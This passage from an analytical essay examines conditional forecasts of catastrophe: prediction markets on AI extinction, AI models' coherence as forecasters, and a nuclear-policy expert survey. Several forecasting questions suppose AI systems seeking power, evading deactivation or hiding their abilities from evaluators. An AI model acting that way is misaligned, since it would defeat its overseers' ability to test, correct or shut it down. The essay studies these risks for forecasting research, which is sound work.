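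Manifold has separate markets on the disempowerment itself and on the series' question about an AI that developers shut down for seeking power. Combining these prices with the conditional ones gives the baseline that each pair implies. All three rows should give the same baseline, because the outcome is the same.

| Condition | Extinction if it holds | Extinction if it does not | Price of the condition | Implied baseline |
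|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% | 34% | 17% |
| AI shut down for seeking power by 2050 | 45% | 13% | 66% | 34% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% | not needed | between 5% and 13% |

The markets on the conditions had only five and eight traders, and their prices may have moved since. But the last two rows conflict at any prices that leave a shutdown possible or the revenue growth uncertain, because the shutdown pair implies a baseline of at least 13% and the revenue pair implies one of at most 13%. In a busy market, traders would profit from the inconsistency until it disappeared, but here they could earn only a few units of play money.

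### What volunteers add to an invited panel

On Metaculus, general questions attract many more forecasters than the specific conditional questions that matter for policy. For example, 433 people have forecast whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and 241 answered a conditional question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. Their community forecast was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. By October 2024, only 12 people had answered a question about shutting down an AI that seeks power, which is about as many as researchers could recruit directly.

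Self-selected crowds can differ a lot from panels. Those 12 forecasters put the chance of the shutdown at 70%, and Manifold's traders at 66%. McCaslin's superforecasters had given 38% on average and the experts 54%. People who expect dramatic events from AI may be more likely to seek out such questions.

A crowd's median can also hide strong disagreement. When 44 people had answered the extinction question, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and an average of 19.1%. Half of them were at 1% or lower, so the other half averaged at least 37%. That resembles the split between the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 debate, although nobody chose these forecasters for their opposing views. The median later rose to 2% as more people answered, which could mean that the earlier forecasters became more worried or only that the newcomers were more worried than they were.

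Unlike panel members, volunteers can update after every incident, their records on other questions are available, and they aren't chosen through an organiser's contacts. But a panel's organiser can require members to answer every part of a question, return incoherent answers for revision, and survey the same people again in 2030.

### A workshop on AI policies

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, invited about 20 forecasters and experts to a two-day workshop. According to Metaculus, five or six people answered a typical question. One question was about software that lets a language model call itself repeatedly to carry out long tasks. The median forecast was a 90% chance that such systems would recursively improve themselves if the government did not restrict models' access to their own programming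 interfaces, and 67% if it did. Participants gave the restrictions a 7% chance of being adopted by 2027.

These answers imply a relative risk of 0.74 compared with no restrictions, and Metaculus concluded that the restrictions were among the most promising policies. But participants also gave a 5% chance to the government adopting both the restrictions and a ban on releasing powerful models openly, and a 60% chance of self-improvement if it did. If 5 of the 7 percentage points of probability for the restrictions come from cases with both policies, the 67% is mostly a forecast for the combination. The remaining 2 points, where the government adopts the restrictions without the ban, then have a risk of about 85%, close to the 90% without restrictions. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, that 85% would be 76%. With so few forecasters, the workshop's results are not enough to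 tell which of the two policies reduces the risk.

The outcome being forecast was also AI self-improvement, not catastrophe. Participants gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. They gave American limits on computing power a 30% chance after a moderate AI disaster, against 10%, so in their forecasts the adoption of limits was itself a sign of danger.

### Markets that return the stake

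Conditional markets refund every bet if the condition fails, which discourages traders from studying unlikely policies. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 12 cents, and a trader thinks it is worth 20. If the condition is certain to hold and the contract pays after five years, she expects to earn about 11% a year. If the condition has only a 10% chance of holding, she will probably just get her 12 cents back, and her expected return falls to 1.3% a year, often less than a savings account would pay. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines paying interest on traders' committed money. Interest would compensate her for waiting, but she would still expect to gain less than a cent per contract from researching a policy that will probably never pass.

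If the worst outcomes happen, the money is also worthless to the winner. Seven people had traded in Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which was priced at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, commented there that if AI killed that many people, in most cases it would kill everyone. The market could pay out only if half a billion people died and Manifold kept working.

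One pair of questions in the Manifold series resembles a test of policy. The price of extinction was 66% if AI killed over a million people before 2050 and the response was insufficient, and 4% if the response was adequate. Taken literally, these prices imply that an adequate response would cut the risk by 94%. But the question counts a response as insufficient if experts later judge that it has not reduced the risk, so the condition largely assumes the result. The condition also names no law that a government could pass, and the prices come from the same two traders. Metaculus's community forecast that the response would be insufficient was 75% from 23 people in December 2024 and 80% from 34 people by October 2025.

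### Have markets been accurate, and have they changed decisions?

The evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary markets. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic exchange, had an average error of 1.33 percentage points on the eve of elections and did better than polls more than 100 days ahead. Larger exchanges have a more mixed record. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports a study by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges even though traders had staked more than $2 billion.

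Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, describes a study of 2.24 million resolved Kalshi markets, which found that prices behave more like probabilities as the event approaches. A market on extinction by 2100 could be decades from resolving, so there is less reason to read its price as a probability. Conditional markets would also take longer to build up a track record. If governments adopt one in ten of the policies that traders bet on, an organiser needs 1,000 pairs of markets, with one market in each pair conditional on the policy being adopted and the other on it not being adopted, to score 100 forecasts of what happens with the policy.

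Markets have had little visible influence on decisions. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal markets, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) says that some did better than others but all were small. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some markets that choose policies directly, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting the market to choose the worse option. That result is a reason for officials to treat market prices as advice rather than let them determine policy.

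### AI models as forecasters

Too few people answer conditional questions, but AI models can answer any number of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which combined forecasts from several models rivalled those of groups of people, which is a lower standard than matching superforecasters.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested models on 1,499 questions about late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.206. These scores rank the models against one another, but comparing the models with skilled people would require both to answer the same questions.

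Getting a conditional forecast from a model usually means asking for the baseline, the probability of the condition and the two conditional forecasts in separate conversations. The model cannot see its other answers, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that they usually contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) provided an early set of tests for consistency, including some for conditional probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* used stock market data and found that models differ more in coherence than in accuracy, so picking the most accurate model does not ensure that its conditional forecasts are consistent.

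The best models now give nearly coherent probabilities on artificial problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven leading models short sets of records, such as a fault inspection log, and asked for each part of the total-probability formula separately. He then compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models also nearly always passed a test of P(U|do(C)), the probability if somebody imposes the condition. But the table they received listed the confounding factor, information that forecasters of catastrophe lack.

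Potash left out events with a probability below 10%, the range catastrophes fall in. He measured the gaps in log-odds, a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. If the average gaps were the same size in log-odds at low probabilities, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap would move a 1% forecast to about 1.08%, and the gap of Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model, would move it to about 1.45%. A policy that cuts risk by a quarter would move a 1% forecast to 0.75%, a smaller shift than the one from Haiku's gap.

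On the related task of revising probabilities given new evidence, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally break Bayes' rule, the formula for doing this, but improve drastically when they can reason at length and run code. More reasoning alone did not make the models Potash tested more coherent. Of those models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used the fewest reasoning tokens, the units of text that models process.

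Incoherence is a useful warning because it is visible before the outcome is known. In each model Potash tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors against the known truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Correcting the answers is harder because the more accurate one differed between models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, its implied answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* warns that forcing the numbers to agree can improve one forecast while worsening another, and recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each.

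### What cheap forecasts can fix

Potash's 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4. At that price, a researcher could get one baseline, plus three numbers for each of McCaslin's 75 questions, for about 60 cents, though forecasts that require web searches would cost more. Human forecasters would have needed about 25 hours each. Models could rate the questions that the one-minute filter discarded, answer in several wordings, and forecast every combination of indicators without getting tired.

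AI systems can also write the questions. Bosse's system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, then had other AI agents reject the vague, trivial or unanswerable ones. An expert checked 100 of the final 1,499 and found three that needed cancelling. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the full set need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that their system makes errors on about 5% of questions when it settles them by itself. The largest group, 337 questions, concerned regulatory and policy actions, which could serve as parents in conditional pairs. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and trained a small model on them, which made its forecasts more accurate and more consistent.

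These methods all depend on questions that resolve. Bosse's system rejects any question unless an AI agent is very certain that it can be settled automatically, which rules out questions about extinction by 2100. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on questions whose answers were already in the news. A model can learn from such questions to forecast next month's vote on an AI law, but they give it no feedback on whether the law would prevent a catastrophe.

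Asking a model the same question a thousand times also doesn't correct its consistent errors. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap in Potash's test, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around a coherent value, so averaging several would help, while Gemini's contradictions persisted however he worded the question. Using models from different companies may not help much, because they were probably trained on many of the same books, articles and published estimates of AI risk. That alone could make them agree closely about a treaty, and they would do well at predicting one another's medians under reciprocal scoring. A model's training data may even include Metaculus's 2%, in which case its forecast partly repeats the crowd's.

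## Whether conditional estimates differ by more than noise

Asking an AI model the same question many times, or asking many people, cancels random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the median expert says that one policy would cut a risk by 25% and another by 20%. A funder can rely on that order only if a second group of similar experts would probably give it too. The nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues includes enough information about the spread of individual answers to check this. Its data can separate the strongest policies from the weakest, but not policies ranked next to each other.

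### Whether one person's answers fit together

Noise can appear within one person's answers. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 of the 647 sets of answers in the debate between AI sceptics and worried participants, for breaking the total-probability identity or implying a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. Four of the 13 came from a single question, on whether superforecasters would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to 5% or more. That question is easy to get wrong because a sceptic who starts at 0.1%, and would move to 5% if other superforecasters did, can give that event at most a 2% chance.

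Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster who picked both the probability of the condition and the conditional forecast at random would sometimes pass their check. This would happen 56% of the time with a baseline of 25%, but less than 1% of the time with a baseline of 0.1%.

In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues dropped fewer than 5% of forecasts for incoherence, though 50 of the 151 participants lost at least one. Some questions lost a much larger share of their answers. All 110 experts estimated the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030, but the published figures on how such a detonation would change the risk cover only 87 of them. Some of the other 23 may have put the baseline risk at zero, which makes a relative risk impossible to calculate.

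Williams and colleagues describe errors of direction, such as lowering a forecast both if an event happens and if it does not. Forecasts can avoid this error and still break the identity. Suppose a forecaster has a baseline of 5%, gives an event a 5% chance, and puts the risk at 15% if it happens and 4% if it does not. Her conditional forecasts lie on either side of her baseline, but their weighted average is 4.55%. The gap of 0.45 percentage points is almost as large as the 0.5-point reduction in risk that the median expert expected from failsafe reviews.

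The experts' answers about Taiwan fail a different check. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Multiplying the two implies that about 58% of the catastrophes this expert foresees would follow an invasion. But when Williams and colleagues asked which conflict would be the primary cause of a catastrophe, the median share for China and the United States was 10% to 15%. Both answers can be right only if most catastrophes that followed an invasion were mainly caused by some other conflict. The medians come from partly different people, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not a fourfold one. The same check on fighting between Russia and the United States gives about 16%, which is reasonably close to the 20% to 25% that experts assigned to Russia and NATO.

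The estimates for the six policies raise a similar question. A crisis communications network that cuts the risk by 25%, followed by failsafe reviews that cut the remaining risk by 20%, would remove 40% of the original risk. The median expert thought that all six policies together would remove 50%, so the other four would cut the remaining risk by only 17%. But combining the experts' separate estimates for those four in the same way gives a cut of 41%.

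The difference could reflect sensible reasoning about overlap, since the network, the reviews and limits on AI in nuclear command all guard against false alarms. But the superforecasters gave a 42% cut for the whole package, more than the 36% their separate estimates multiply to. Medians need not multiply like one person's estimates, so neither result proves that anyone was incoherent. Still, a funder would get a different estimate of a test ban treaty's value if the other policies were already in place.

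### The spread between people and between policies

The table shows how much participants thought each policy would cut the risk. The middle half is the range that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of answers.

| Policy | Experts: median cut (middle half) | Experts expecting no effect | Superforecasters: median cut (middle half) | Superforecasters expecting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
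| Crisis communications network | 25% (10–51%) | 11% | 15% (5–29%) | 5% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% (6–39%) | 22% | 10% (2–25%) | 5% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% (4–40%) | 22% | 7% (2–17%) | 14% |
| Test ban treaty | 10% (0–33%) | 39% | 5% (0–20%) | 32% |
| End to president's sole authority | 10% (0–25%) | 28% | 3% (0–17%) | 27% |
| Treaty on bomb material | 9% (0–22%) | 42% | 3% (0–11%) | 35% |

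Among experts, the medians for the best and worst policies are 16 points apart, while the middle half of answers about the network alone spans 41 points. An estimate therefore depends more on which expert gives it than on which policy it concerns. A government that consulted one randomly chosen expert about each policy could easily rank the policies in reverse order.

This spread would not matter for ranking if optimists just gave higher numbers for everything. Williams and colleagues also had each participant rank the policies, which removes that kind of difference. When deciding where to send $500 million, 70% of experts put the network in their top three out of nine, 61% failsafe reviews, 52% limits on AI, and only 17% the treaty on bomb material. The superforecasters' shares were 77%, 62%, 46% and 18%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, and both groups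 found it independently. The order of the middle policies is much less certain, since experts gave failsafe reviews an average rank of 3.5 and limits on AI 3.6.

Resampling the AI debate gave a similar result. In every resample of the worried group, the question about explosive economic growth was more informative than almost every other question, so a group of eleven can identify a clear leader if there is one. The sceptics' leading question beat each of the others in only about three-quarters of the resamples.

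Many possible warning signs did not change the median nuclear forecast. Besides accidental detonations, summits and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, these included a North Korean nuclear test, submarines becoming easier to detect, the United States rejoining the nuclear deal with Iran, and a terrorist attack in India that India blames on Pakistan. In most of these cases "no change" was the most common answer, but many participants expected a change and disagreed about its direction. A median change of zero can therefore mean either that participants think an event is irrelevant, or that they think it is important but disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

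### Agreement on proportions, disagreement on levels

The median expert's baseline was five times the median superforecaster's, but the two groups were much closer on the policies' effects. Williams and colleagues averaged each person's relative risks for five of the six policies, leaving out the change to the president's sole authority because many people thought it would be harmful. The median of these averages was 0.75 for experts and 0.82 for superforecasters.

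Forecasters can agree on relative risk because a policy usually acts on one step towards a disaster. Suppose one forecaster expects a serious nuclear crisis every ten years and another expects one every fifty. If both think a better communication network would prevent a quarter of the escalations that would otherwise happen, both will give it a relative risk of 0.75. They disagree about how often crises happen, which the network doesn't change. But they would disagree about relative risk if they expected different kinds of crisis. If one thinks misunderstandings cause 80% of the risk and the other thinks they cause 20%, a network that prevents half of these misunderstandings cuts the risk by 40% in the first forecast and 10% in the second.

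Individual answers partly support this explanation. The middle half of experts' answers about the network runs from a 10% to a 51% cut in risk, a fivefold range. In percentage points of risk, the same group's answers run from 0.02 to 4.4, a range of more than 200-fold. Expressing the effects as relative risk therefore removes most of the disagreement, but the remaining disagreement is still larger than the differences between policies.

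The agreement could also come from habit. People asked for the effect of a plausible policy may pick a modest round number, such as 10% or 25%, whatever their theory of nuclear war. Williams and colleagues found no clear connection between participants' average relative risk and their views on whether deterrence is fragile or whether a first strike would escalate, though one would expect such views to affect estimates of a policy's benefit. In one of the rankings, however, superforecasters who thought deterrence fragile gave the network an average rank of 1.7, against 3.5 for those who thought it robust (p = 0.005). This suggests that people relied on their theories more when ranking policies than when estimating percentages.

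More experienced experts also expected the policies to have smaller effects. A panel of veterans and a panel of newcomers would therefore report different effects even if both panels were large enough to remove random error.

### Averages that hide opposite opinions

The question that the worried AI participants found most informative was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in some year up to 2070. Six of them thought such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five thought it would raise the risk. Of all 22 participants, ten would raise their forecasts, eight would lower them, and four would not change them.

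Two worried participants, under the pseudonyms Vincent and Stella, explained why. Vincent thought growth on this scale would mean AI had become very powerful, and so more dangerous. Stella noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she reasoned that if it resolved as true, people would have learned to control powerful systems. The first two rows of the table give their answers, and the third averages them. The last column is the share of uncertainty that knowing the question's answer would remove.

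| | Chance of the growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Baseline | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% | 19% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% | 18% |
| Average of the two | 43.5% | 30.5% | 16.9% | 20% | 2% |

Each forecaster would learn a great deal from the answer to this question, but a hypothetical forecaster who held their average views would learn almost nothing. The question therefore ranks near the top if a researcher scores each person and then averages the scores, but towards the bottom if she averages the forecasts first. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the two methods can give quite different results for the same forecasters.

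The averages are also incoherent, even though each person's figures are coherent. The first three figures in the bottom row imply a baseline of 22.8%, not 20%. A mismatch of a few points between a group's published figures therefore does not show that anyone in the group made a mistake.

The same split affects the question of whether an evaluator would find that AI models can replicate and evade deactivation. That question seemed the most likely to reduce disagreement between sceptics and worried participants. Five of the worried participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points after such a finding. Another would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide its abilities and only a safe one would demonstrate them.

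For policies, a researcher should report both the median estimate and the share of people who expect the policy to raise the risk. Experts' median estimate was a 10% cut in risk both for ending the president's sole authority and for the test ban treaty, but 8% of experts thought ending sole authority would raise the risk, while none thought the treaty would.

### How the question affects the answer

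People who believe a probability is tiny have trouble saying how tiny. One sceptic in the AI debate directly estimated the risk at 0.2%, but their answers to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of smaller questions about AI risk implied about 0.002%. The sceptic explained that they had been hedging upwards, partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and thought they shouldn't use so many significant digits. They then lowered their direct estimate only to 0.1%.

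Another sceptic started at one in 100 million and ended at one in a million, after "endlessly arguing with myself" about the number of zeros. A third had typed the wrong number of zeros. No plausible policy would change these people's estimates by as much as their own doubts or typing errors did. Their estimates can still be useful in a group median, but the difference between two estimates from the same person cannot measure a policy's effect unless the person gives both in one sitting, with the first in view.

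Percentages make this harder. A forecaster with a baseline of 1% who answers in whole percentages can record only that a helpful policy has no effect or that it eliminates the risk. The median superforecaster's 15% cut for the network would lower the median baseline from 1% to 0.85%. Asking for odds ("one in how many?") lets the forecaster record this change in whole numbers, as a move from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 118. Asking directly for relative risk avoids small numbers, but it also makes it easier to give a round number without working out what it implies. A researcher could assign the three formats at random and check whether they produce the same ranking.

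Asking people about a policy's effect may also push them to report one. Among superforecasters, 95% said that failsafe reviews would lower the risk, but a quarter of the group put the reduction at 2% or less. About 60% would raise their forecasts after an accidental detonation, but the median increase was so small that the published multiplier rounds to 1. These may be careful judgements that the effects are real but small, or token answers from people who felt that zero would look lazy or overconfident.

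A placebo policy would help to tell an expected effect from noise. Researchers could include a measure that nobody expects to matter, such as moving an arms-control secretariat to another city. If the median forecaster says the move would cut the risk by 3%, then the superforecasters' 3% for the treaty on bomb material is no evidence that they expect the treaty to work. The placebo would have to look serious enough that participants didn't recognise it as one.

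The timing and order of questions can also create apparent effects. The average baseline of McCaslin's superforecasters nearly quadrupled between two surveys less than a year apart. Comparing the baseline from the first survey with a conditional forecast from the second would make even a useful policy seem to raise the risk. Asking for both in the same survey would avoid this, and having half of the participants answer the policy questions first would show how much the order matters.

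### Learning or deference

Discussion can bring people's forecasts closer together without improving anybody's judgement. The reasons sceptics gave for revising their AI forecasts include both learning and deference. Two sceptics gave reasons that did not depend on what anyone else believed. One had concentrated on extinction before 2100, then realised that a collapse before that date would also count, even if extinction followed only in 2120 or 2220. The other decided there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was already too low and raised it tenfold.

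Another sceptic cut their estimate without giving a reason and later doubled it "in light of most people being above me". Such deference can be reasonable, because the median of a group is usually more accurate than a typical member. But it adds no information to the group, since the median already included the other people's views. Some revisions are only partly deference. One sceptic raised their estimate after a discussion about why AI systems might seek power, and also because someone in it was more worried than they had expected.

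Rosenberg and colleagues faced the same problem in explaining why changes of mind among trusted peers were such informative indicators. They think the most likely reason is that careful people changing their minds would be a sign of new evidence, but they have not ruled out social pressure. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some forecasters only the others' numbers, some only the others' arguments, and some neither. If forecasters who see only the numbers revise as much as those who see only the arguments, most of the convergence is deference. The revisions of outbreak forecasts after the laboratory trial could also reflect either new evidence or social pressure.

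Deference also makes a panel effectively smaller. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, *n* members provide as much information about the average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 96 experts who gave usable answers about the network are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Researchers should therefore collect independent answers before any discussion and calculate the margin of error from those.

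### How many forecasters it takes to separate two policies

Take the network and failsafe reviews, whose median cuts among experts were 25% and 20%. In a bell-shaped distribution, the width of the middle half divided by 1.35 gives the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The widths of 41 and 33 points give standard deviations of about 30 and 24 points. The standard error of a median, which measures how far it typically varies from one sample to the next, is about 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. If *n* experts assess the network and a different *n* assess the reviews, the standard error of the difference is

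1.25 × √(30² + 24²) / √*n*, or about 49/√*n* points.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level when that difference is 2.8 times its standard error. Here the standard error would have to be about 1.8 points, which requires roughly 750 experts for each policy.

The number falls if the same people assess both policies, because someone who is optimistic about one is probably optimistic about the other. The table gives the number for two assumed correlations between a person's answers, and for comparisons with a larger gap or a smaller spread.

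| Comparison | Gap between medians | Separate groups, people per policy | Same people, correlation 0.5 | Same people, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and reviews, experts | 5 points | 750 | 510 | 320 |
| Network and reviews, superforecasters | 5 points | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| Network and treaty on bomb material, experts | 16 points | 60 | 40 | 30 |

These figures are approximate because the real distributions are skewed and bunch at round numbers. They still explain why the nuclear survey, with about 95 usable experts and 37 superforecasters, could show that the network was more popular than the treaty but could not reliably show that it was more effective than the reviews. Even with a correlation of 0.8, 96 experts would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

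A survey would need fewer experts if it asked them directly which of two policies would reduce the risk more. If 60% of experts favour the network, about 190 respondents would be enough to show that it has majority support, and if 65% do, about 85 would be enough. This question would not measure how much better the network is, which a funder needs to know if one policy costs more.

Finding enough experts is a bigger obstacle to a larger study than money. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 before prizes, so 1,500 people would cost about $790,000, which is little next to a $500 million grant. The researchers emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks, but 171 of the people who registered had enough experience, and 110 of those finished the first survey. Even the most favourable design for comparing the network with the reviews would need about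 three times as many participants.
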